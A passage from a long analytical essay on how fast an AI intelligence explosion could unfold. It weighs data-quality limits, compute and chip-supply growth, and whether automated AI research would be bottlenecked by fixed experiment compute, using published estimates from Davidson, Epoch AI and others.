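Once AI can do the research, he does not expect quantity to matter much. Better software means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, and researchers can use the same data in one experiment after another. The software loop also runs on fixed hardware, so a developer could not process vastly more data even if it existed. (He treats algorithms that need more training compute to work well as a separate problem.)

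Data quality is more of a concern. So far, developers have improved their data mainly by finding good existing material or paying skilled people to produce more. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Davidson calls the best data obtainable this way the *human-quality ceiling*. To go beyond it, AI would have to create better examples than any person could provide. For instance, it might think about a problem for a very long time, then train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. This should be possible, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but it would take a lot of compute.

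The ceiling matters because much of measured algorithmic progress may come from better data, as Reed says and Davidson accepts. If so, forecasts that extrapolate from past algorithmic progress to a software explosion depend on data continuing to improve at the same rate. But Davidson has some evidence that the effect is small. Data in many fields has been approaching the ceiling for years, and progress in those fields may not have slowed.

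Davidson is also concerned that AI would create its own shortage of training data by inventing new methods. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for the new design. A good human researcher could learn it from a few papers, but a model with poor sample efficiency could not. AI might therefore match people at research on existing methods but fall behind them when working on its own inventions. It could write the missing tutorials and exercises, but that would take time and compute. Davidson calls this extra time and compute a *paradigm tax*, and it would mostly disappear once AI learned as efficiently as people do.

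Neither problem would end the acceleration, in his view, because each would slow every step by about the same amount. All progress above the human-quality ceiling has to do without better human examples, and every new technique arrives without a human literature. Suppose that three equal steps of progress would take 12, 9 and 6.75 months if data were no problem:

| | Data no problem | Every step takes 50% longer | Delay factor grows by a third each step |
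|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Second step | 9 months | 13.5 months | 18 months |
| Third step | 6.75 months | 10.1 months | 18 months |

With a constant delay of 50 percent, each step still takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the returns to research, r, are unchanged. If the pattern continued, all the steps would take at most 72 months in total, instead of 48. In the last column, the steps take 1.5, 2 and 2.67 times as long as they would without a data problem, so the acceleration disappears.

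Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on the delay factor staying roughly constant. It might grow for a while, because the first designs that AI invents could resemble the transformer closely enough for existing writing to help, while later designs might have little in common with it. But this source of growth would end once human writing no longer helped at all, and to cancel the acceleration in this example, the delay factor would have to keep growing by a third at every step. Better learning methods would meanwhile reduce the delay factor.

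When the delay begins, the acceleration could still appear to have ended. If the 50 percent delay began only at the third step, the first four steps would take 12, 9, 10.1 and 7.6 months, so progress would slow down at the third step and speed up again at the fourth.

Davidson also describes a case with the opposite effect. If good data has been getting harder to find as developers approach the ceiling, this has slowed progress by more each year. Above the ceiling, the slowing effect would stop growing, so progress would accelerate more than past trends suggest. He leans towards a single slowdown instead, because he sees a clear difference between collecting good data and having to create it.

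He would be surprised if data made a software explosion take more than twice as long. This is a judgement, since he has no measurement of the resources needed to produce superhuman training data. If he is right, an explosion that would otherwise take four months would take at most eight, which is still fast.

### From computer tasks to the rest of the economy

In reply to Reed about the jobs left to automate after AI research, Davidson distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Davidson expects a software explosion to produce a method that learns at least as efficiently as people do. The AI would still need data on each job, but only about as much as a human trainee needs.

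Davidson thinks companies could collect this data quickly. If 1,000 people in some occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share, because their data may be all that protects them from competitors. He replies that an AI developer could pay more than the data is worth to its owner, or train a version that only that company can use. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

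His argument works only if a method developed on computer tasks learns messy physical and social work about as efficiently. AlphaZero and the transformer only partly support this. They show that a method can work in a new field, but not that it will learn from little data there. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, and the transformer needed a great many pictures before it handled images well.

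Human learning is a better precedent, since it evolved for hunting on the savanna and people now use it for string theory. But it was selected for how well it worked in the real world and only later applied to abstract problems, while an AI company would be going from abstract problems to the real world. Reed makes a related point about *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning on the job. He doubts that automated researchers could tell which continual learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to test the methods on.

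Davidson answers that AI companies, unlike evolution, can aim for transfer and measure it. They could develop a method on coding and mathematics, then test it on a complicated video game, specialised accounting software and a few physical jobs. They would keep revising it until it did well on tasks it was not designed for. A method is less likely to do well by accident on many unrelated tasks than on one, so these tests would be better evidence of transfer than a single test, even if they are mostly more benchmarks, as Reed might object.

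Reed has to assume either that such a method would fail outside the computer or that real experience would accumulate too slowly even for an AI that learned as well as a person. Robotics is evidence against the second assumption. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people need very little training to operate today's robots remotely and do useful work with them. An AI that learned as people do could therefore take over much physical work without new hardware or huge datasets, and many copies could practise at once.

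Practising in parallel doesn't help when a single result takes years to appear. A thousand copies of an AI could each run a shop for a month, and none would learn which decisions keep a company healthy for twenty years. Transformer reports that both sides mostly accept such delays, and gives the example of an anti-ageing medicine that might take 60 years to test.

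## How quickly model size and compute can grow

Larger models and training runs need more chips, which people have to manufacture, house, power and connect. This takes much longer than changing a program, so hardware is the input that best supports the case for a slow takeoff. But a developer can get around the limit once, by moving chips it already has into a single training run.

### What limits the size of a model

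Larger models need more training text. If developers increase model size and training text in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, a fivefold increase in compute, which takes about a year, is enough to train a model only 2.2 times as large.

Developers also have to run the model fast enough for people to use it. Chips keep the parameters in fast memory and reread them each time the model produces more text. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov (2026) calculated how large a model each generation of hardware can serve. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of this memory. If half of it stores intermediate results for the text the model is working on, the other half has room for 640 billion parameters at half a byte each.

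Developers can split a larger model across several servers, but each token then has to pass through the servers in sequence. At 80 tokens a second and about three tokens per pass, each pass can take at most 37.5 milliseconds. A pass takes about 30 milliseconds on two servers and about 40 on three, so the largest practical model on this hardware has to fit on two servers, which limits it to about 1.3 trillion parameters.

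In 2024 developers had enough training compute for a model more than three times that size. Newer hardware has largely removed the problem. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips works like one server with 14 terabytes of memory, and two racks can serve a model with 27 trillion parameters. Nesov estimates that the training compute available in 2026 would suit a model with about 10 trillion parameters. These are guesses about what hardware allows, because the leading companies don't publish their models' sizes.

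Chips that share a model also have to exchange intermediate results and, during training, combine the adjustments that each group of chips has calculated from its own portion of the text. If the links between them are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting, so a thousand chips spread over ten sites are much less useful for one training run than a thousand in one building.

Memory and communication between chips matter just as much when AI is in use. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that raw computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, a measure that accounts for both, grew 4.6-fold.

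### Smaller models and mixtures of experts

Developers often choose a smaller model than their training compute allows because it costs less to run. A model of Chinchilla's size uses about 140 billion operations for each token it produces. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model half that size can reach the same loss if it trains on 2.6 times as much text. Training the smaller model takes about 30 percent more compute, but producing each token takes half as much. The smaller model uses less compute in total once it has produced about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 tokens for each of a billion users.

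The mixture-of-experts design lowers the cost in another way, by sending each token through only part of the model. Compute depends mainly on the *active* parameters, the ones that a given token uses, while memory depends on the total. Nesov's hypothetical model for 2026 has 10 trillion parameters, of which 1.3 trillion are active. Training it on 160 trillion tokens would take

6 × (1.3 × 10¹²) × (160 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

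or about an eighth of what it would take if every token used all 10 trillion parameters.

According to a comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, GPT-4 activates roughly one in eight of its parameters, and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, roughly one in thirty. By the estimates Nesov uses, activating one in eight gives the same benefit as tripling training compute, and activating one in thirty the same as a sixfold increase. But the ideal amount of text per active parameter rises by the same factors, so a shortage of text reduces the benefit.

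With this design, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much compute went into a model. Nesov expects the largest models to grow from 10 trillion parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028, a factor of 24, with only about 15 times as much pretraining compute.

### Growth in training compute and in the supply of chips

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, and the figure for total computing capacity comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

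| | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months |
| Computing power of all AI chips in the world, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Computing power per dollar of AI chips, since 2023 | 1.5-fold | 21 months |

These rates can't all continue. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock of chips will soon grow at about the same rate, because recent sales make up most of it. Training compute can grow faster than the stock only while training runs get longer or use a larger share of the chips.

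The highest estimate of training compute in Our World in Data's database is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. That is 1,600 times Chinchilla's training compute. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no estimate, so the true record may be higher.

### Chips, power, money and construction

TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, said in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on new capacity. Customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

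*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the power needs of the leading systems doubled every year. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts, enough for 250,000 households. After five more doublings, the leading system of 2030 would need almost 10 gigawatts.

In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that growth in compute would slow because larger projects take longer. Investors can't be sure what a much larger investment will earn, so they tend to pay for one expansion, see how the resulting products sell, and then decide on the next. The *lead time*, from planning a project to using the result, depends on its size:

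| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
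| About $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. At the time, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and this was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. The dollar value of its compute would then grow only about 1.5-fold a year on average over the decade.

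The effect could be smaller. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, though projects of that size typically take one to two years. A government in a hurry might speed up construction similarly. Epoch AI also considered it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months.

A year later the leading companies had not slowed down. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The forecast could still be right, because a company can keep up this growth for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

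Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how long frontier labs can keep increasing their compute faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80 percent within five. After that they can grow only about as fast as the industry. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

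Growth in the largest data centres may already be slowing. The capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026 that was SpaceX's Colossus 2, with the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing larger opens before then, the maximum will have grown about 2.5-fold in 14 months, compared with the fourfold growth implied by the earlier trend.

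### American and Chinese data centres

Global growth rates don't show the large differences between countries. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much power the buildings could supply to chips, and inferred which chips were inside from Huawei's sales records. They concluded that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s (likely range 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated later in November, implies a figure closer to 5 percent.

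Limits on chips and memory help explain the gap. US export controls have left Huawei with slower and less efficient chips, and it is short of fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China will produce for it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. China has plenty of energy, and construction has not been unusually slow. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing land in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025. Later buildings took about two years each, much like gigawatt-scale sites elsewhere.

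A Chinese developer that discovered a much better algorithm would therefore have far less hardware to use it on than an American one, which could start a huge training run on existing hardware.

### Moving existing chips into one training run

If a training run uses a fraction *s* of a developer's chips, moving the rest to it can multiply its compute by at most 1/*s*. A run that uses 10 percent of the chips can grow at most tenfold. Further growth requires new hardware or a longer run.

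The practical limit depends on what the other chips are doing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. In 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments, not to final training runs. Suppose a developer uses 10 percent of its chips for the main run, 40 percent for experiments and 50 percent for users:

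| Chips moved to the main run | Increase in its compute | Time to grow as much at 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half of those used for experiments | 3-fold | 8 months |
| All of those used for experiments | 5-fold | 12 months |
| All the others | 10-fold | 17 months |

The last option would cut off every customer and stop all other research. Real fleets are also hard to combine. Anthropic, for example, uses three kinds of chip in data centres owned by several companies.

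A rough calculation for OpenAI gives a step of similar size. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, each able to do about 10¹ⵏ operations a second. Running at 40 percent of that speed for three months, they could do about 5.4 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly six times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If the fleet quadruples in 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, it could do about 23 times that estimate in three months by the end of the year. Training compute would take a little under two years to grow 23-fold at its usual rate.

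Any compute beyond that would have to come from chips that others own. OpenAI had about a tenth of the AI compute operating in the world at the end of 2025, so a government that commandeered the rest could add roughly nine times what OpenAI already had. Little of this hardware seems to be idle. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, and the price of renting AI chips rose about 30 percent in 2026.

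A large stock of unused chips would weaken the argument for a slow takeoff, because construction times limit how fast people can add hardware but not how fast a developer can start using chips that already exist. A developer with a thousand times more chips than its training runs needed could increase its training compute a thousandfold in one step.

Even a tenfold increase in training compute could be enough for a fast takeoff if far superhuman AI needs only ten times as much compute as human-level AI. A developer could then get from one to the other in a single training run, without better algorithms. If far superhuman AI needs a thousand times as much, compute would still have to grow another hundredfold after the tenfold increase, which would take about five years at 2.5-fold growth a year.

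### How long a training run takes

Moving the chips may take only days, but the developer still has to wait for the run to finish. Epoch AI found that the length of training runs for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold per year since 2020. If run length had stayed constant, training compute would have grown about 3.6-fold per year instead of fivefold. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027.

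Very long runs are wasteful because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose the effective compute available per day to a new run grows by a factor G each year, and a run can't benefit from improvements made after it starts. For a model due on a fixed date, the best length is

1 / ln(G) years

The best length for a training run is nine months if G is 3.8, about three and a half months if G is 30, and about seven weeks if G is 1,000. A developer in a fast takeoff would therefore choose shorter runs.

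The developer could also use the extra chips to finish a training run sooner, without increasing its compute. With ten times as many chips, a three-month run might in principle take nine days, though communication between the chips would make it longer. A run that uses ten times as much compute on ten times as many chips still takes three months. That is short compared with a five-year wait for hardware, but it could be most of a takeoff that needs only one tenfold increase in compute.

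## Whether AI research can speed up on fixed compute

Moving existing chips into one training run increases a developer's compute only once. After that, for takeoff to outpace hardware growth, AI researchers would have to improve software with the chips they already have. This would take compute as well as ideas, because researchers can rarely tell which changes to a model will help without running experiments.

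A sceptic can accept that a million AI researchers would plan experiments better than a few thousand people do, but still argue that research would stop speeding up once they were getting as much as possible out of the available compute. Progress would then slow, because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion.

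### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists use a production function to describe how output depends on several inputs. Davidson applies a common one to AI research:

Y = (a × K^p + (1 − a) × L^p)^(1/p)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each scaled so that today's value is 1. The number a sets how much compute matters today compared with labour, and p sets how easily one can replace the other. (This p is unrelated to the one in Davidson and Houlden's formula for doubling times.) The *elasticity of substitution* is 1 / (1 − p). An elasticity of 2 means that when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company uses about 2 percent more compute per researcher.

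If p is negative, L^p shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed at 1, the pace then approaches a ceiling of

a^(1/p)

Davidson sets a to 0.5. The ceiling is then 32 times today's pace (0.5^(−5)) if p is −0.2, and 4 times (0.5^(−2)) if p is −0.5. Adding more or smarter researchers could not raise the pace above that ceiling. If p is zero, there is no ceiling.

| p | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | With unlimited labour |
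|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

Davidson reports that estimates of p from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings of about 2 to 100. Epoch AI took an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing, equivalent to a p of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. It concluded that a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold.

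The ceiling also depends heavily on a. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of AI companies' research spending. If a is two thirds, the ceiling at p = −0.2 is 7.6 instead of 32.

Even a high ceiling on research effort would eventually stop the acceleration. Suppose the returns to research, r, are exactly 1, so each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the last. If research effort is already at its ceiling and the next doubling takes one month, the following ones take two, four, eight and sixteen months, so software improves about thirtyfold in 31 months. If research effort could keep doubling along with software, the same improvement would take five months.

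### Davidson's reasons to expect a weak bottleneck

Davidson thinks that p for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. One reason is that economists have measured p under very different conditions, where the amount of labour per unit of capital often varies only about twofold. By the formula, doubling the labour makes research 41 percent faster if p is 0 and 37 percent faster if p is −0.5. That difference would be easy to miss in a study, even though a p of −0.5 means that adding labour can never make research more than 4 times faster, and a p of 0 implies no limit.

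Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that companies need time to invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory might take years to do this, but Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

Economic studies usually measure the effect of adding workers, but in a software explosion the workers would also get smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The guess is about human researchers, but it suggests that better researchers get much more out of the same compute.

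Doubling the efficiency of algorithms also doubles the number of experiments that the same chips can run on models of a given ability. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for ten years, so researchers can run fewer such experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

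AI researchers might also learn more from small experiments, stop failing ones early, or improve the programs that let a model use tools. Davidson points out that only one of these routes has to work. After discussing them with AI researchers, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful. His argument depends heavily on that judgement, and nobody has seen research with abundant labour and fixed compute. If a is two thirds, even a p of −0.2 would give a ceiling he considers implausible.

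He put the chance of a software explosion at 10 to 40 percent. His demanding definition required effective compute to grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He expects compute to matter little until AI labour is about 100,000 times the human contribution. But with a thousand times as much labour, research already goes 10 times as fast if p is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if p is 0. A year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks in the first case and less than two in the second.

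### A company with one slow researcher

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the formula gives absurd results for other starting points. He imagined a company with today's compute and only one researcher, a person of ordinary ability who thinks at a tenth of normal speed. With p at −0.5, the formula implies that replacing this person with billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only four times as fast. Real AI companies have no superintelligent staff, yet they make progress far more than four times as fast as that one person would.

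Davidson replied that the calculation applies only where both inputs are scarce. The company with one researcher would have more compute than it could use, so *a* could not be 0.5 there. Today's AI companies pay talented researchers very high salaries, and those researchers ask for more compute, so neither input seems to be the only bottleneck.

Greenblatt's argument from history is harder to answer. He estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown about 100 million-fold since 2012, while research labour had grown only about a hundredfold after allowing for duplicated work. If p were −0.4 and both inputs mattered equally today, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by about a quarter of one percent, which is very hard to believe. A p of −0.4 also implies that companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper,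 but they haven't. Davidson found this argument compelling and became more confident that p in the simple formula is above −0.2.

A strong bottleneck fits the history better if K stands for the number of near-frontier experiments, those that each use, say, 1 percent as much compute as the largest training run. A company with enough compute for ten of its largest runs can do 1,000 of them. If its compute and its largest run both grow tenfold, it can still do only 1,000. Davidson guesses that this number has fallen slightly over the past decade, so neither input has outgrown the other by much.

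Another of Greenblatt's thought experiments also applies to the version with near-frontier experiments. He asked how fast OpenAI would make progress if its staff thought ten times as slowly and its best researcher were only as good as its typical one today. If progress would be about ten times slower, it would be a strange coincidence if the gains from better researchers ran out just at the level of OpenAI's present staff. Davidson considers this the strongest argument against that version, though not a decisive one.

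### How AI companies have spent their money

In 2025 Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years from 2014 to 2024. If companies can easily replace labour with compute, they should buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages.

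The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when research compute was the input. At that value, compute and labour would replace each other easily, and adding labour could speed up research without limit even if compute stayed fixed. The estimate was −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when the input was the number of near-frontier experiments instead. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this one is close enough to zero to be consistent with no substitution. In that case, extra researchers without extra experiments would add nothing.

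The answers differ because compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of an operation falls tenfold while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, so each near-frontier experiment costs ten times as much. A company with the same staff and wages buys a hundred times as much compute, enough to run the same number of near-frontier experiments as before. It responded strongly to a lower price if we count operations, but if we count experiments, it bought the same number at ten times the price, as if nothing could replace them.

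Whitfill and Wu preferred the second version, but their data are particularly weak there. They did not know how much compute most companies used for research, so they estimated it by multiplying each company's training compute by a fixed ratio from OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, so the data could hardly have shown companies replacing them with labour. They acknowledged that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

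In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute mixed. They also explain that better algorithms would not relieve a shortage of near-frontier experiments, because the same improvements make both experiments and the largest training runs more efficient. A company could therefore still do only as many experiments per training run as before.

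If the elasticity is below one, Whitfill and Wu's model allows a software explosion only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, human researchers could have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that more modelling of the existing data would add little. They proposed giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improved its algorithms. They also proposed testing how well methods developed in small training runs work in large ones, and measuring how much software progress comes from better data. Full-scale tests would need as much compute as training a leading model, which few organisations could afford.

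A year later, nobody had filled the gap. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) still list randomised budgets for labour and compute among the experiments they would like companies to run. They suggest using AI labour instead of human labour to make the experiments cheaper. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

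The survey would need very precise answers, because doubling the labour has almost the same effect whether p is 0 or −0.5. An experiment with AI labour could vary the amount of labour far more. The formula predicts that a team with a thousand times as much labour as another, and the same compute, would work 32 times as fast if p is 0 and about four times as fast if p is −0.5.

METR has run a similar test on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human labour produced gains for longer. The limit on current agents may be a lack of good ideas rather than a lack of compute.

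### Estimates of the returns to research

Fixed compute can stop the acceleration even if there is no ceiling on research speed. If p is 0 and compute accounts for two thirds of research spending, doubling labour alone makes research only 26 percent faster. Ho and Whitfill calculate that r is divided by three under these assumptions, which brings all of their estimates of r below one.

Those estimates began well above one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares them with other published figures, including one that Ege Erdil and colleagues calculated from computer chess:

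| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running AI, with other measures | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |

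Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that transformers use. They also tried measuring it by OpenAI's staff and compute. With their figures, efficiency grew by 1.1 a year on a natural-log scale and research inputs by about 1.15, which gives an r of about 0.96. Including researchers at universities and other companies would raise r, because their efforts probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's.

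Chan and colleagues show how much progress could speed up if r is above one. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields to get an r of about 1.4, and assume that the first doubling of software takes four and a half months. Under these assumptions, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

However, they also assume that doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace of progress. If as much parallel effort were wasted as Davidson and Houlden assume, a tenfold acceleration would take about six years with the same r and starting pace.

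### Efficiency and capability together

Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress that a single r combines. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster but then has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, the same chips spread the same amount of labour over more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to research exceed one for both capability and efficiency.

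Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 2.51-fold a year and research staff 2.36-fold. The efficiency returns are therefore

ln(2.51) / ln(2.36) ≈ 1.07

with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The capability returns are 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. They come from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work still left to people.

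The 60 percent depends on how working hours are spread across short and long tasks. Tadepalli estimates this from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including every task longer than one hour would reduce the figure to about 30 percent.

In 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs, an explosion occurred 49 percent of the time. In another 37 percent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. The reverse happened in 7 percent, and neither improved fast enough in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the input ranges, which were chosen to cover the published evidence. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations in the fifth where it was slowest and in 85 percent of those in the fifth where it was fastest.

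This model counts only the compute used to run AI researchers. It omits the compute they would need for experiments and for training new models, so the 49 percent figure does not account for the bottleneck that Epoch AI and Davidson disagree about. Counting experiment compute as a research input would raise the growth rate of inputs from 0.86 to about 1.15 on a natural-log scale and lower the central estimate of the efficiency returns to 0.8.

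The model also leaves out possibilities that could make an explosion more likely. In the model, AI never automates all of the research, and an AI that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as more efficient at that task.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, with r at 1, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which is about 9 percent per point over 16 points of progress on the index. By that figure, the whole loop now has roughly 60 percent of the strength it needs to sustain acceleration, compared with 10 to 20 percent by Naam's estimate. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also expect the gain per point to keep rising.

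### How fast algorithms have improved

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ too much to show whether r is above or below one. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to pretrain a language model to a given performance halved every 8.4 months. In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and other colleagues, reported faster progress, which Chan and colleagues give as a doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months, or 6.3-fold a year. In February 2026, Ho estimated that progress across all software was tenfold a year.

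The table lists these rates alongside the others cited by Tadepalli and by Cunningham and colleagues. The last column gives the logarithm of each rate divided by the logarithm of Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff.

| Measure of efficiency | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| All software (2026 estimate) | 10-fold | 2.7 |
| Training compute for a given capability (December 2025 estimate) | 6.3-fold | 2.1 |
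| All software (2025 estimate) | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
| Cost of running open models that reach a given score in science | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Pretraining compute for language models (2024 estimate) | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Training compute for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Pretraining compute for small models | 1.5-fold | 0.5 |
| Gains that don't depend on model scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Cheaper pretraining does not necessarily make a finished model cheaper to run, and that running cost determines how many AI researchers a company can run. The figure of 3.2 is for running costs, but it comes from a few open models over a short period, and the true value could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.8.

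The implied values of r also depend on whose staff growth is counted. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector have grown by only about 23 percent a year, and using that figure would make every r in the table about four times as high. The sector-wide figure might be the better choice if companies get many of their ideas from outside researchers, but not if most outside work never reaches the leading models.

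### Algorithms that work best at large scale

The last two rows of the table are low because many improvements save little compute in small training runs and much more in large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without certain innovations, then extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and changes that help equally at any scale contributed only a factor of 2.6. The transformer, for example, saves a lot of compute in large training runs but fairly little in small ones.

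Some designs save more compute at larger scales, which makes it harder to separate the contributions of software and hardware. For example, a new design might halve the compute needed for training at today's scale and cut it to a tenth after available compute has grown a thousandfold. Much of the later benefit would come from having more chips, but estimates of algorithmic progress usually credit all of it to the design. If compute were fixed, the extra benefit would never arrive, so r would be lower than historical data suggest.

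Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which

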